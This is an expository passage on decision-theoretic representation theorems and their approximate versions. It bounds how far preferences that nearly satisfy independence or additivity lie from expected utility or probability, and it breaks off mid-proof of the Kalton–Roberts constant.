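# Rationality Representation Theorems for Nearly Optimal Agents

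## What representation theorems say, and what "nearly optimal" can mean

Decision theory studies how agents (people, firms, programs) choose when they cannot be sure what their actions will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number, weighting each number by the outcome's probability, and picking the option with the highest total. Hardly anyone does this arithmetic, but a representation theorem can show that an agent's choices fit the rule anyway. Such a theorem has the form "if an agent's choices meet these conditions, then there is a function that the choices maximise", and it holds however the agent makes its choices. The conditions are called axioms, and most of them sound undemanding, for instance that preferences should not run in a circle.

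Real agents violate the axioms, often slightly and sometimes badly. The textbook theorems assume the axioms hold exactly, so they imply nothing about these agents. Whether a weaker conclusion still follows depends on how we define approximately satisfying an axiom, and there are several ways to define it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces utility with an example of three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ordering doesn't show how much better Cardiff is than Bangkok. To measure that, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and find the p at which the traveller is indifferent between them. If p is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok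 has utility 3/4, the expected utility of the lottery. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, and the traveller's choices would be the same.

Suppose that the trip to Cardiff depends on an airline that may cancel, which would leave the traveller in Amsterdam. No probability of cancellation is given, so the traveller needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world before the traveller learns which one is true. If the prior probability that the flight runs is 0.8, the booking is worth 0.8 and is better than Bangkok, but if it is 0.7, Bangkok is better.

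### Four exact theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) took the probabilities as given and derived the utilities. Their theorem has four axioms about an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes L₁ at least as much as L₂, and L₂ at least as much as L₃, then it likes L₁ at least as much as L₃ (transitivity). Under the same conditions, some mixture of L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good to it as L₂ (continuity). Its ranking of two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third (independence). Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that any other function that works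 equals au + b for some positive a and some b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero point and unit.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) derived the probabilities as well. His agent ranks acts, and an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. For example, the act of cracking one more egg into an omelette gives a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. The agent has to rank all such assignments, including ones nobody could perform, like getting miserably wet whether or not it rains. The best known of Savage's seven postulates is the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates it with a race between horses A, B and C. Someone who prefers $100 if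 A wins to $100 if B wins must keep that preference when both bets also pay $100 if C wins. Other postulates require that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on the state, that the size of a prize does not affect which event the agent would rather stake it on, and that, for any strict preference between acts, the states can be divided finely enough that changing an act's outcome on any one piece does not overturn the preference. If the postulates hold, there exist a unique probability function P (finitely additive, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up) and a utility function u, unique up to positive affine transformation, such that the agent ranks each act f by the sum of u(f(s))P(s) over the states s.

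In the 1940s Abraham Wald, another statistician, instead took the losses as given and asked which decision rules are worth considering. A decision rule turns an observation into an action, perhaps a randomised one, and has an expected loss in each state. One rule dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, and a rule that nothing dominates is admissible. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) starts from the case where there are finitely many states and the losses are finite. In that case every admissible rule is Bayes, meaning that it minimises expected loss under some prior. Conversely, every rule that is Bayes under a prior giving each state positive probability is admissible. With infinitely many states, an admissible rule can fail to be Bayes.

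A payoff table from *Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) illustrates both halves. An opponent's two moves, ℓ and r, serve as the states, and higher numbers are better.

| Action | ℓ | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 4 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| e | 4 | 0 |

Neither a nor b beats c in both columns, but tossing a fair coin between them does, with an average of 2.5 in each. So c is not admissible, and no prior makes it best, because a is better if ℓ has probability one half or more and b is better otherwise. Action e shows why the converse needs a prior with no zeros. It is optimal for an agent certain of ℓ, but it is not admissible, because a is just as good in ℓ and better in r.

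The economist Sydney Afriat (1967) used only a finite list of purchases and the prices at the time, without lotteries or states. A buyer who takes bundle x when y would have cost no more reveals that x is at least as good as y, and strictly better if y would have cost less. Suppose a shopper buys two apples when apples cost $2 and pears $1, and two pears in a week when the prices are reversed. Each time the other bundle would have cost half as much, so each bundle is revealed to be strictly better than the other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles of revealed preference, of any length, that contain at least one strict step. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem as an equivalence: the data satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every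 observed bundle the best affordable one. Both conditions are also equivalent to the existence of numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0, one pair for each purchase t, with uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all s and t, where pₜ is the list of prices and xₜ the bundle. A linear program can check whether such numbers exist. The theorem requires the utility function to be strictly increasing because a constant one would fit any data.

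### Three ways to be nearly rational

One option is to require the axioms to hold only up to some error. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, motivate this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most respondents preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so anyone who made both choices violated independence. But under a standard fitted model of such choosers, raising the 25% to 27% is enough to make the second preference agree with the first. The violation, at least on these four lotteries, therefore measures 0.02 in probability. The main attraction of this approach is that an experimenter can measure such an error without knowing anyone's utility function.

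Another option is to bound the value lost through the agent's choices. An agent is epsilon-optimal if it falls short of the best attainable value by at most epsilon. The traveller with a prior of 0.8 who picks Bangkok gives up 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05. This is the usual notion in computer science, and Chambers and Echenique trace it to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. It requires a utility function and, where the probabilities are not given, a prior. A rule is called epsilon-Bayes if its expected result is within epsilon of the best under some prior. An epsilon-optimal agent can still violate the axioms outright. Suppose three options are worth 0, 0.01 and 0.02. An agent that picks the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first is choosing in a cycle, yet it never loses more than 0.01 on any choice.

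One can also weaken dominance. A rule is epsilon-admissible if no available alternative does better by more than epsilon in every state. This definition needs utilities but no prior. In Battigalli's table, the coin toss between a and b beats c by 0.5 in both columns, and no other mixture has a larger guaranteed advantage, so c is epsilon-admissible for any epsilon above 0.5. The expected loss under a particular prior can be much larger. An agent that gives ℓ a probability of 0.9 expects 3.7 from a and 2 from c, so choosing c loses 1.7.

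These errors come in different units. The first is an amount of probability, and the other two are amounts of utility. Afriat's efficiency index, which measures how far a buyer's budgets must shrink before the contradictions in the purchases disappear, is a fraction of the budget. Translating an epsilon of 0.02 from one sense to another therefore requires a theorem.

### Stability, and why it needs a scale

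The theorems that do this are stability results. They show that whatever almost satisfies a condition is close to something that satisfies it exactly, and they bound the distance. The subject goes back to a 1940 talk by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, who asked whether a map that almost respects the structure of a group must be close to one that respects it exactly. *On the Stability of One-Dimensional Wave Equation* (Jung, 2013) reproduces his question. Donald Hyers answered yes for additive functions. If f(x + y) differs from f(x) + f(y) by at most ε for all x and y, then some exactly additive function T differs from f by at most ε everywhere. The stability constant, the factor that converts the error in the condition into a bound on the distance, is 1.

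Brzdęk (2014), in *On Ulam's Type Stability of the Cauchy Additive Equation*, gives a general version of this result in which the permitted error may depend on the size of x and y, and points out that it fails when the error may grow in proportion to them. For example, the function f(x) = x ln x on the positive numbers misses additivity by at most (x + y) ln 2, which is proportional to the inputs. But its distance from any line kx, as a multiple of x, is |ln x − k|, which has no upper limit. Anderson (1986), in *"Almost" implies "near"*, identifies a broad class of properties for which anything that almost satisfies the property is near something that satisfies it, though how near has to be worked out case by case.

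In decision theory, the nearby object is a utility function. In Chambers and Echenique's results, relaxing an axiom yields two functions, u and v. The function u represents what the agent actually prefers, v satisfies the axiom exactly, and the two differ by at most some δ that shrinks with the error in the axiom. Let x be the option with the highest v. For any other option y, u(x) ≥ v(x) − δ ≥ v(y) − δ ≥ u(y) − 2δ. So if someone maximises v on the agent's behalf, the agent loses at most 2δ, as measured by u.

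The size of the difference between two utility functions is meaningful only once their scale is fixed. If u and v differ by 0.1, dividing both by a thousand reduces the difference to 0.0001 without changing any preference. A normalisation, a choice of zero and unit, rules this out. For lotteries, Chambers and Echenique make both functions run from 0 to 1 and agree on every sure prize, so δ is a fraction of the utility gap between the worst prize and the best. For bets on money, they give a sure amount c the utility c, so the error is a sum of money.

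However, the significance of an error bound depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a utility function describes a holidaymaker's preferences to within 0.05 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. That is a fairly good description. If we add a plane crash as the new zero, with Amsterdam at 0.99 and Cardiff still at 1, an error of 0.05 is five times the difference between the two cities, and a function within that bound could rank them in the wrong order. A small normalised error is informative only about choices where the difference in utility is large compared with the error.

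### Existence and identification

Every theorem so far, exact or approximate, gives some representation that fits the agent or comes close. A separate question, which economists call identification, is whether the agent's behaviour singles out that representation among the many that might fit.

The four theorems differ in how precisely they determine an agent's utilities and probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Savage's theorem also determines the probabilities, but partly because it assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state. Pawitan and Lee mention health insurance as a case where this assumption looks wrong, since money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill. If utility may vary with the state, one can raise the probability of illness, scale down the utilities in that state to compensate, and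 predict the same choices. Wald's theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but often a wide range of priors will do. Choosing a from Battigalli's table, for example, shows only that the agent gives ℓ a probability of at least one half. Afriat's utility function is only ordinal, since, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, any increasing transformation of it passes the same test.

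Even the strong uniqueness results assume that we know the agent's whole preference relation, but an observer has only finitely many choices. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) gives an example of how this can matter. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the subject always prefer more. However many pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1 the experimenter has tried, some continuous preference fits every answer and still ranks 0 above 1. With answers for all the infinitely many pairs, continuity would rule it out. Better data alone is not enough, so the experimenter also has to restrict which preferences are possible, for example by requiring that more is better. A later version of the work, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019), uses a weaker restriction called local strictness. It requires that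 whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options close to x and y for which the preference is strict. Together with some technical conditions, this makes every sequence of fitted preferences converge to the true one. Utility functions are harder to recover. In the 2018 paper, a suitable selection of fitted utilities converges, but an arbitrary one need not.

Even a unique representation might only summarize an agent's choices, without corresponding to anything in the agent. Many economists are content with such a summary, but Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue on such grounds that representation theorems cannot tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are.

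The more error one allows, the easier it is to find an exact maximiser near the agent, but the more maximisers fit. In the traveller example, with the utilities known and the prior unknown, an exact maximiser who turns down the risky booking and takes Bangkok must think the probability of the flight running is at most 0.75. If the traveller may lose up to 0.05 on a choice, the limit rises to 0.80. At a tolerance of 0.25, the choice is compatible with certainty that the flight will run, so an observer learns nothing about the prior from it.

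## Expected utility when the independence axiom holds only approximately

The independence axiom makes utility linear in probability, and Kahneman and Tversky's respondents violated it. Chambers and Echenique show that if an agent violates it only slightly, some expected utility function closely describes the agent's preferences. Their bound on the error is the size of the violation times a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of prizes. An older theorem about nearly convex functions reduces this factor to roughly the logarithm of that number. The factor can't be made much smaller, because some agents' errors nearly reach this smaller bound.

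### A utility scale made of chances

Suppose that an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous. Suppose also that no lottery is better than the best prize or worse than the worst prize, and that the agent prefers a larger chance of the best prize (with the worst prize otherwise) to a smaller one. Then for each lottery p there is exactly one chance of the best prize, u(p), that the agent finds as good as p. For example, if a traveller's best prize is a trip to Cardiff, the worst is a trip to Amsterdam, and a trip to Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, then u of the trip to Bangkok is 3/4.

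This u represents the agent's preferences even if the agent violates independence, because a better lottery always matches a larger chance of the best prize. An experimenter can measure u for a lottery p by giving the subject a list of choices between p and steadily rising chances of the best prize, and noting where the subject switches.

If independence holds, the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts. A coin toss between Cardiff and Bangkok should then be worth 0.875, halfway between 1 and 3/4. Suppose the traveller finds the toss only as good as a 0.86 chance of Cardiff. The discrepancy is 0.015. Chambers and Echenique require every such discrepancy to be smaller than some number ε:

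|u(λp + (1 − λ)q) − λu(p) − (1 − λ)u(q)| < ε

for all lotteries p and q and every mixing proportion λ. They call this condition ε-reduction of compound lotteries, a compound lottery being one whose prizes are themselves lotteries.

Suppose there are d + 1 prizes. Their theorem is that under ε-reduction and the background assumptions above, there is an expected utility function ℓ that agrees with u on every sure prize and differs from u by less than dε on every lottery. The function ℓ averages the utilities of the sure prizes, weighted by their probabilities, and it is the only expected utility function that agrees with u on every sure prize.

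The proof removes one prize at a time. A lottery over three prizes is a mixture of the first prize with a lottery over the other two. By ε-reduction, u of the whole lottery is within ε of the probability-weighted average of the utilities of these two parts. The lottery over the other two prizes also has an error of less than ε, which is multiplied by that lottery's probability, so the total error is less than 2ε. Each further prize adds at most another ε, so a lottery with k possible prizes has an error below (k − 1)ε. Most laboratory lotteries have two or three possible prizes, so their error is below ε or 2ε, even when the whole experiment uses dozens of prizes.

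An observer who knows ε can therefore bound the value of every lottery after measuring only d − 1 prizes, because the best and worst prizes have utilities 1 and 0 by definition. With ten prizes, eight measurements fix ℓ, which then predicts the value of every lottery over the ten to within 9ε.

As a partial converse, if u is within ε of an expected utility function that agrees with it on the sure prizes, then reduction holds up to 4ε. The factor of 4 allows for other ways of assigning numbers to the agent's preferences. When u is the scale of chances defined above, the factor is 2, since the mixture and the average of its two parts each contribute an error of at most ε. A small violation therefore implies a nearby expected utility function and vice versa, although the factor d in one direction means that the size of the violation and the distance to that function can be quite different.

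By the calculation in the previous section, if someone maximises ℓ on the agent's behalf, the agent loses at most 2D, where D is the largest difference between u and ℓ. Here the loss is at most 2dε, measured as a chance of the best prize. By the same reasoning, if ℓ is higher for one lottery than for another by more than 2D, the agent prefers the first lottery.

### Relaxing independence directly

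Chambers and Echenique also relax the independence axiom in its usual form, which concerns indifference and mixing. Suppose the agent is indifferent between p and q. Under exact independence, it remains indifferent when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery r. Under ε-independence, it is indifferent between a mixture that gives p weight α and one that gives q some weight α′, where α and α′ differ by less than ε. The 2 percentage points in the Allais example of the previous section are a difference of this kind.

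This axiom gives a weaker bound, (d + 1)²ε. The proof replaces the prizes in a lottery, one at a time, with equally good chances of the best prize. Each replacement can shift every weight by up to ε, so after d + 1 replacements each of the d + 1 weights may be off by (d + 1)ε. Whether a converse holds is an open question.

The bound need not grow with the square of the number of prizes. In a mixture of two lotteries, p and q, we can replace first p and then q with equally good chances of the best prize. Each replacement shifts the mixing weight by less than ε, so together they shift it by less than 2ε. The utilities of p and q differ by at most 1, so the utility of the mixture is also off by less than 2ε. Therefore ε-independence implies 2ε-reduction, and the theorem about reduction gives a bound of 2dε. For ten prizes, the bound falls from 100ε to 18ε.

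### The Allais choices

Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries are variants of an example by the economist Maurice Allais. In their experiment, 80% of respondents chose the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000. At least 45% must have made both choices, which violates independence.

Chambers and Echenique represent such a person by cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With parameters that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated in 1996, a chance p of winning x has the value g(p)·x^0.54, where

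g(p) = a / (a + b)^(1/0.74), with a = p^0.74 and b = (1 − p)^0.74.

If a sure 4,000 has a value of 1, the sure 3,000 is worth 0.856 and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.700, so the person takes the sure 3,000. In the other pair, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.251 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.249, so the person narrowly prefers the chance of 4,000. Raising the 25% to 27%, as in the previous section, increases that lottery's value to 0.262, which is more than enough to reverse the choice. In the model, about 25.3% is already enough.

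However, the ε in the theorems has to cover every lottery, not just the four choices that the adjustment repairs. To measure the discrepancy as a probability, let 4,000 be the best prize and nothing the worst. The person in the model is indifferent between a sure 3,000 and a 93.7% chance of 4,000. If reduction held exactly, a 25% chance of 3,000 would be as good as a quarter of that, or a 23.4% chance of 4,000. In the model it is only as good as a 19.8% chance, a discrepancy of nearly 0.04.

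Other lotteries require a larger ε than the famous paradox, which seemed to need only a tiny one. The same person finds a sure 2,070 as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, so by exact reduction an 80% chance of 2,070 should be as good as a 64% chance of 4,000. In the model it is only as good as a 53% chance. If a prize of 2,070 is available, then ε is at least 0.11, and the theorem allows u and ℓ to differ by about 0.2 even with only three prizes. An expected utility function is therefore only a rough guide to this person's preferences.

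Chambers and Echenique state that their adjustment concerns only the choices in the paradox. They also compare the model with expected utility over all chances of winning a single best prize, and the two valuations differ by at most about 0.1. In this comparison, u includes the distorted probabilities. On the scale of chances used in the proof of their theorem, u has no error on such lotteries by construction. The distortion then appears in lotteries that involve intermediate prizes.

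### From the number of prizes to its logarithm

Removing prizes one at a time can give a much larger error bound than repeatedly splitting a lottery in half. Suppose a lottery gives each of four prizes with probability 1/4. Removing one prize at a time takes three splits, which the agent reaches with probabilities 1, 3/4 and 1/2, so the total error is at most 2.25ε. Dividing the lottery into two pairs and then dividing each pair also takes three splits, but the agent reaches each of the last two with probability 1/2, so the total error is at most 2ε. The difference is small with four prizes, but with 1,024 equally likely prizes the bound is 10ε for repeated halving and about 512ε for removing one prize at a time.

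In general, each split adds an error of at most ε times the probability of reaching it. The total error is therefore at most ε times the average number of splits between the whole lottery and the prize that comes up. Each split is like a yes-or-no question about which prize the agent won, so the error is at most ε times the average number of questions needed to identify the prize, if we choose the questions as well as possible. For example, suppose one prize has probability 0.9 and 1,023 others share the rest equally. If we ask about the most likely prize first, we need about ten more questions only one time in ten. The average is then about two questions, so the error is at most about 2ε.

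*Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants* (Dilworth, Howard and Roberts, 2018) derives the same quantity from a problem that doesn't involve agents. A function is convex if its value at a mixture is never more than the weighted average of its values at the parts, and ε-convex if it is never more than that average plus ε. The paper gives the largest value that an ε-convex function on a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in other dimensions) can take at each point if it is zero at the corners. The set of all lotteries over d + 1 prizes is a simplex with a sure prize at each corner. The largest value at each point is ε times the smallest possible average of whole numbers m₀, …, m_d, weighted by the probabilities of the prizes, where the sum of 1/2^m over the possible prizes must not exceed 1. This condition is Kraft's inequality from information theory. Whole numbers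 satisfy it exactly when some set of yes-or-no questions identifies each prize in that number of questions, so the largest value is also ε times the smallest average number of questions needed to identify the prize.

The maximum occurs where all prizes are equally likely. As a multiple of ε, it is

κ(d) = ⌊log₂ d⌋ + 2(d + 1 − 2^⌊log₂ d⌋)/(d + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

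To apply this to preferences, let h = u − ℓ. Since ℓ is exactly linear, subtracting it does not change the discrepancies in reduction, so the value of h at any mixture is within ε of the average of its values at the parts. Hence both h and −h are ε-convex, and both are zero at the sure prizes because u and ℓ agree there. Applying the theorem of Dilworth and colleagues to each shows that u and ℓ differ by at most κ(d)ε. This bound combines two published theorems, one from decision theory and one from analysis, and needs no assumptions beyond those already made for the linear bound.

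The table gives bounds on the difference between u and ℓ as multiples of ε. For ε-independence, the improved bound is 2κ(d), because ε-independence implies 2ε-reduction.

| Number of prizes | ε-reduction, bound d | ε-reduction, bound κ(d) | ε-independence, bound (d + 1)² | ε-independence, bound 2κ(d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 9 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.40 | 25 | 4.80 |
| 11 | 10 | 3.55 | 121 | 7.09 |
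| 101 | 100 | 6.73 | 10,201 | 13.47 |
| 1,026 | 1,025 | 10.004 | 1,052,676 | 20.01 |

According to Makó and Páles (2012), in *On ϕ-convexity*, Hyers and Ulam proved that every ε-convex function on an n-dimensional set lies within a constant times ε of a convex one, where the constant is n(n + 3)/(4(n + 1)), or about n/4. Green and Cholewa later improved the constant to about half of log₂ n, and Laczkovich showed that it must be at least a quarter of log₂(n/2). Dilworth and colleagues found the exact value, which is half of κ(n). The factor is half because the convex function can be raised to the middle of the gap, so that it errs equally in both directions. Raising it here would break the agreement between u and ℓ on the sure prizes, so the preference bound uses the whole of κ(d).

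An experimenter need not test every mixing proportion. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (1998), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and Estimating the Size of Convex Hulls*, had earlier solved the problem for functions whose error is known only at midpoints. Their constant is ⌊log₂ d⌋ + 1 + d/2^⌊log₂ d⌋, which never exceeds log₂ d + 2. So if reduction holds up to ε for fair coin tosses between lotteries, u differs from ℓ by at most this constant times ε everywhere. Restricting the test to coin tosses raises the factor proportionally less when there are many prizes, from 10 to about 12 with 1,026 prizes compared with 1.67 to 3 with three.

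The bound does not shrink as a lottery approaches certainty. Chambers and Echenique suggest that the approximation should be better there, since u and ℓ agree on sure prizes and both are continuous, though they add that a quantitative result would need much stronger assumptions. The bound stays the same because it depends on how many questions it takes to find out which prize the agent won. If one prize has probability 0.999 and another has probability 0.001, it still takes one question, so the bound is still ε. Unless one of the two prizes is the best and the other the worst, an agent can satisfy ε-reduction while its valuation drops by nearly ε as soon as a sure prize becomes very slightly uncertain. The Allais choosers show a larger version of this drop when they give up expected winnings to keep a sure thing.

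### An agent that likes surprises

An example based on entropy shows that no better argument could remove the logarithm. The entropy of a lottery, in bits, is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over the probabilities p of its prizes. It measures how uncertain the result is, and it equals k for 2^k equally likely prizes. Dilworth and colleagues prove that the smallest average number of questions is at least the entropy and at most the entropy plus one.

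Suppose there is a best prize with utility 1, a worst prize with utility 0, and 1,024 middle prizes with utility 1/2 each, which could be hotels that a traveller likes equally well. The agent values a lottery at its expected utility plus a bonus for suspense. The bonus is ε times the probability of getting a middle prize, times the entropy of the distribution over middle prizes given that the agent gets one. As long as ε is at most 0.05, no lottery is better than the best prize, and the agent meets all the background assumptions. A lottery between only the best and worst prizes gets no bonus, so this valuation is already on the scale of chances.

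The agent violates reduction by at most ε. Mixing two lotteries adds uncertainty only about which one the prize comes from. This adds at most one bit of entropy because there are only two possibilities, so the bonus exceeds the average of the two original bonuses by at most ε. Mixing never lowers the bonus below that average, so the discrepancy is never negative.

Nevertheless, the error builds up. With ε = 0.01, for example, a sure middle prize can have utility 0.50, a coin toss between two middle prizes 0.51, and a coin toss between two such lotteries with no prize in common 0.52. After ten doublings, the lottery covers all 1,024 middle prizes equally and has utility 0.60. The discrepancy at each step is at most 0.01, but the expected utility function that agrees with u on the sure prizes assigns 0.50 to all these lotteries, so its error on the final one is 0.10, or 10ε. There are 1,026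 prizes in total, so the logarithmic bound is about 10.004ε and the linear bound is 1,025ε.

An expected utility function can have a smaller error if it does not have to agree with u on the sure prizes. Valuing every middle prize at 0.55 keeps the error to at most 0.05 in either direction, which is the smallest possible. But any expected utility function values the 1,024-way lottery at the average of the values it gives to the middle prizes, so it ranks at least one of those prizes at least as high as the lottery. Someone who maximises it on the agent's behalf can therefore choose that sure prize over the lottery, even though the agent finds the prize worse by 0.10.

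The example also shows that we cannot treat the middle prizes as a single prize, even though the agent is indifferent between them. We could do so for an exact expected utility maximiser, which would leave three prizes and a factor of 1.67. That would give the wrong answer here, because this agent values being uncertain about which middle prize it will get.

With 2^k middle prizes instead of 1,024, the same construction gives an error of kε, provided that ε is at most 1/(2k). For any constant C, we can choose k larger than C and a small enough ε to make the error exceed Cε, so no single constant works for every number of prizes.

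For infinitely many prizes, *Seven views on approximate convexity and the geometry of K-spaces* (Cabello Sánchez, Castillo and Papini, 2005) uses entropy to build a function on the infinite-dimensional simplex that is 1-convex but not within any finite distance of a convex function. A utility that runs from 0 to 1 cannot be infinitely far from a convex function, but the error can still be a large part of the scale however small ε is. With ε = 0.01 and 2^50 middle prizes, the suspense-loving agent finds the lottery over all of them as good as the best prize for sure, while ℓ assigns it 0.50.

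The difficulty comes from the shape of the set of lotteries, which is a simplex, and not from high dimension alone. Cabello Sánchez and colleagues prove that on a round ball of any dimension, a function that is linear up to an error of ε lies within 224ε of an exactly linear function plus a constant. They have a similar result for cubes. On a simplex, the factor multiplying ε has to grow with the dimension.

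For most purposes, the factor grows slowly with the number of outcomes. With a million outcomes it is just under 20, so a violation of 0.001 guarantees an expected utility function within 0.02. But the number of outcomes can grow very fast as they become more detailed. If each outcome describes the world by fifty yes-or-no features, there are 2^50 outcomes, about a million billion, and the factor is about 50. An agent with a slight taste for suspense about each feature would be an example of the kind just described. The factor is roughly proportional to the number of features, so an agent choosing between lotteries over such detailed outcomes must satisfy independence correspondingly more closely to get the same guarantee.

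## Subjective probability when degrees of belief only nearly add up

The independence axiom concerns lotteries whose probabilities are known. Savage's theorem derives the probabilities from choices, and they are additive, meaning that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up exactly. People's bets often imply degrees of belief that do not quite add up. A theorem from pure mathematics shows that such degrees of belief lie near some additive assignment of numbers, within a distance that does not grow with the number of events. The constant in the theorem is large, so when there are many events, the guarantee is useful only if the beliefs are very nearly additive.

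### Measuring belief with bets

To find out how likely an agent thinks an event A is, we can offer it a choice between two bets with the same prize. One gives the prize if A happens. The other gives it with a known chance, for example if a wheel of fortune stops in a coloured section. The matching probability f(A) is the chance at which the agent is indifferent between the two bets. Because the prize is the same, its utility does not affect the choice. An impossible event has a matching probability of 0, and a certain event has one of 1.

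The function f is additive up to Δ if

|f(A) + f(B) − f(A ∪ B)| ≤ Δ

for all mutually exclusive events A and B, where A ∪ B is the event that one of them happens. If Δ is 0, f is a probability.

In *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) collected matching probabilities from 2,177 people in the Netherlands. The events concerned what a €1,000 investment in the Amsterdam stock index would be worth after six months. Respondents chose three or four times between winning €20 if the event happened and winning €20 if a wheel stopped in the right place, and the chance on the wheel changed with each answer. On average, the matching probabilities of an event and its complement summed to less than 1, but those of two mutually exclusive events summed to more than that of their union. Some people even gave an event a lower matching probability than one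 of its parts.

Von Gaudecker and colleagues use a model in which an event that is neither impossible nor certain has the weight τ₀ + τ₁P(A), where P is a genuine probability. If the person gives each known chance a weight equal to its probability, this weight is the matching probability. Suppose τ₀ is 0.2 and τ₁ is 0.5, and P follows the index's past record, in which the investment ended above €1,100 in 24% of cases and below €950 in 28%. The matching probabilities of these two events are 0.32 and 0.34, which add up to 0.66, but the matching probability of their union is 0.46, so Δ is 0.20. The remaining event has a matching probability of 0.44, so it and the union add up to 0.90 instead of 1. In this model f never differs from P by more than 2Δ. But people's beliefs need not follow the model, so we need a result that holds for every f.

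### A constant for any number of events

Adding up the matching probabilities of the individual states produces an additive function, but each addition can introduce an error of Δ, so the result may differ from f by (k − 1)Δ on an event with k states. For example, suppose that in a race with fifty horses an agent's matching probability for "one of these k horses wins" is 0.0202k − 0.01. This is additive up to 0.01. Each horse has a matching probability of 0.0102, so the fifty sum to only 0.51. Anyone who sold all fifty bets at those prices would be sure to lose money. Yet an ordinary probability of 1/50 for each horse is within 0.01 of f on every event.

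Kalton and Roberts (1983), in *Uniformly exhaustive submeasures and nearly additive set functions*, proved that a good additive approximation always exists. There is a constant K such that, whenever f is additive up to Δ, some additive measure μ satisfies

|f(A) − μ(A)| ≤ KΔ

for every event A. The same K works for three states or three billion. Kalton and Roberts showed that K is at most 44.5. Bondarenko, Prymak and Radchenko, in *On Concentrators and Related Approximation Constants*, lowered this to 38.8, and in June 2026 the bound fell to 18.708. In between, Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016), in *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, obtained 24 for an easier version of the problem, in which the approximation may include a constant term. They also report that a group of computer scientists had proved a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of states in 2015, unaware that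 the 1983 theorem had already removed the growth.

K is at least 3. Gnacik, Guzik and Kania (2020) prove this in *Approximate Modularity* with an example that we can restate as a horse race. There are n stables with k horses each. The agent is certain that a set of horses contains the winner if the set includes all the horses from at least one stable and at least one horse from every other stable. Every other non-empty set has a matching probability of 1/3. Two mutually exclusive sets cannot both have the value 1, and checking the remaining cases shows that f is additive up to 1/3.

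For each of the n stables, a set consisting of that whole stable plus one horse from each of the others has a matching probability of 1. If the stables are large, we can choose the single horses so that they carry almost no weight in μ, and each set then weighs about as much as its whole stable. If μ is never off by more than 1, the stables together weigh at most 2, so with many stables at least one must weigh almost nothing. On the set containing that whole stable, μ is off by nearly 1, which is 3Δ. The multiple of Δ is already about 2.3 with ten stables of ten horses, and 2.63 with twenty stables of twenty.

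A Δ of 1/3 is very large, but the same factor applies to small errors. If f is a weighted average of an ordinary probability (97%) and the function in this example (3%), it is additive up to 0.01, and its distance from every additive measure can be close to 0.03.

### How the proof works

Feige and colleagues give a simplified version of the proof. We first subtract from f the nearest sum of an additive measure and a constant. The remainder g is still additive up to Δ, apart from a constant, and no such sum approximates g better than zero does. Let M be the largest absolute value of g. We need to show that M is at most a fixed multiple of Δ.

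Since zero is the best approximation, g must equal M on some events and −M on others. We can also list the events of each kind, with repeats, so that every state appears equally often in both lists. Otherwise we could reduce the error at both extremes by putting small weights on the states. When g is −M on an event, it is nearly M on the event's complement. So we can combine the events with value M and the complements of those with value −M into one list. On this list, g averages nearly M, and every state belongs to exactly half the events.

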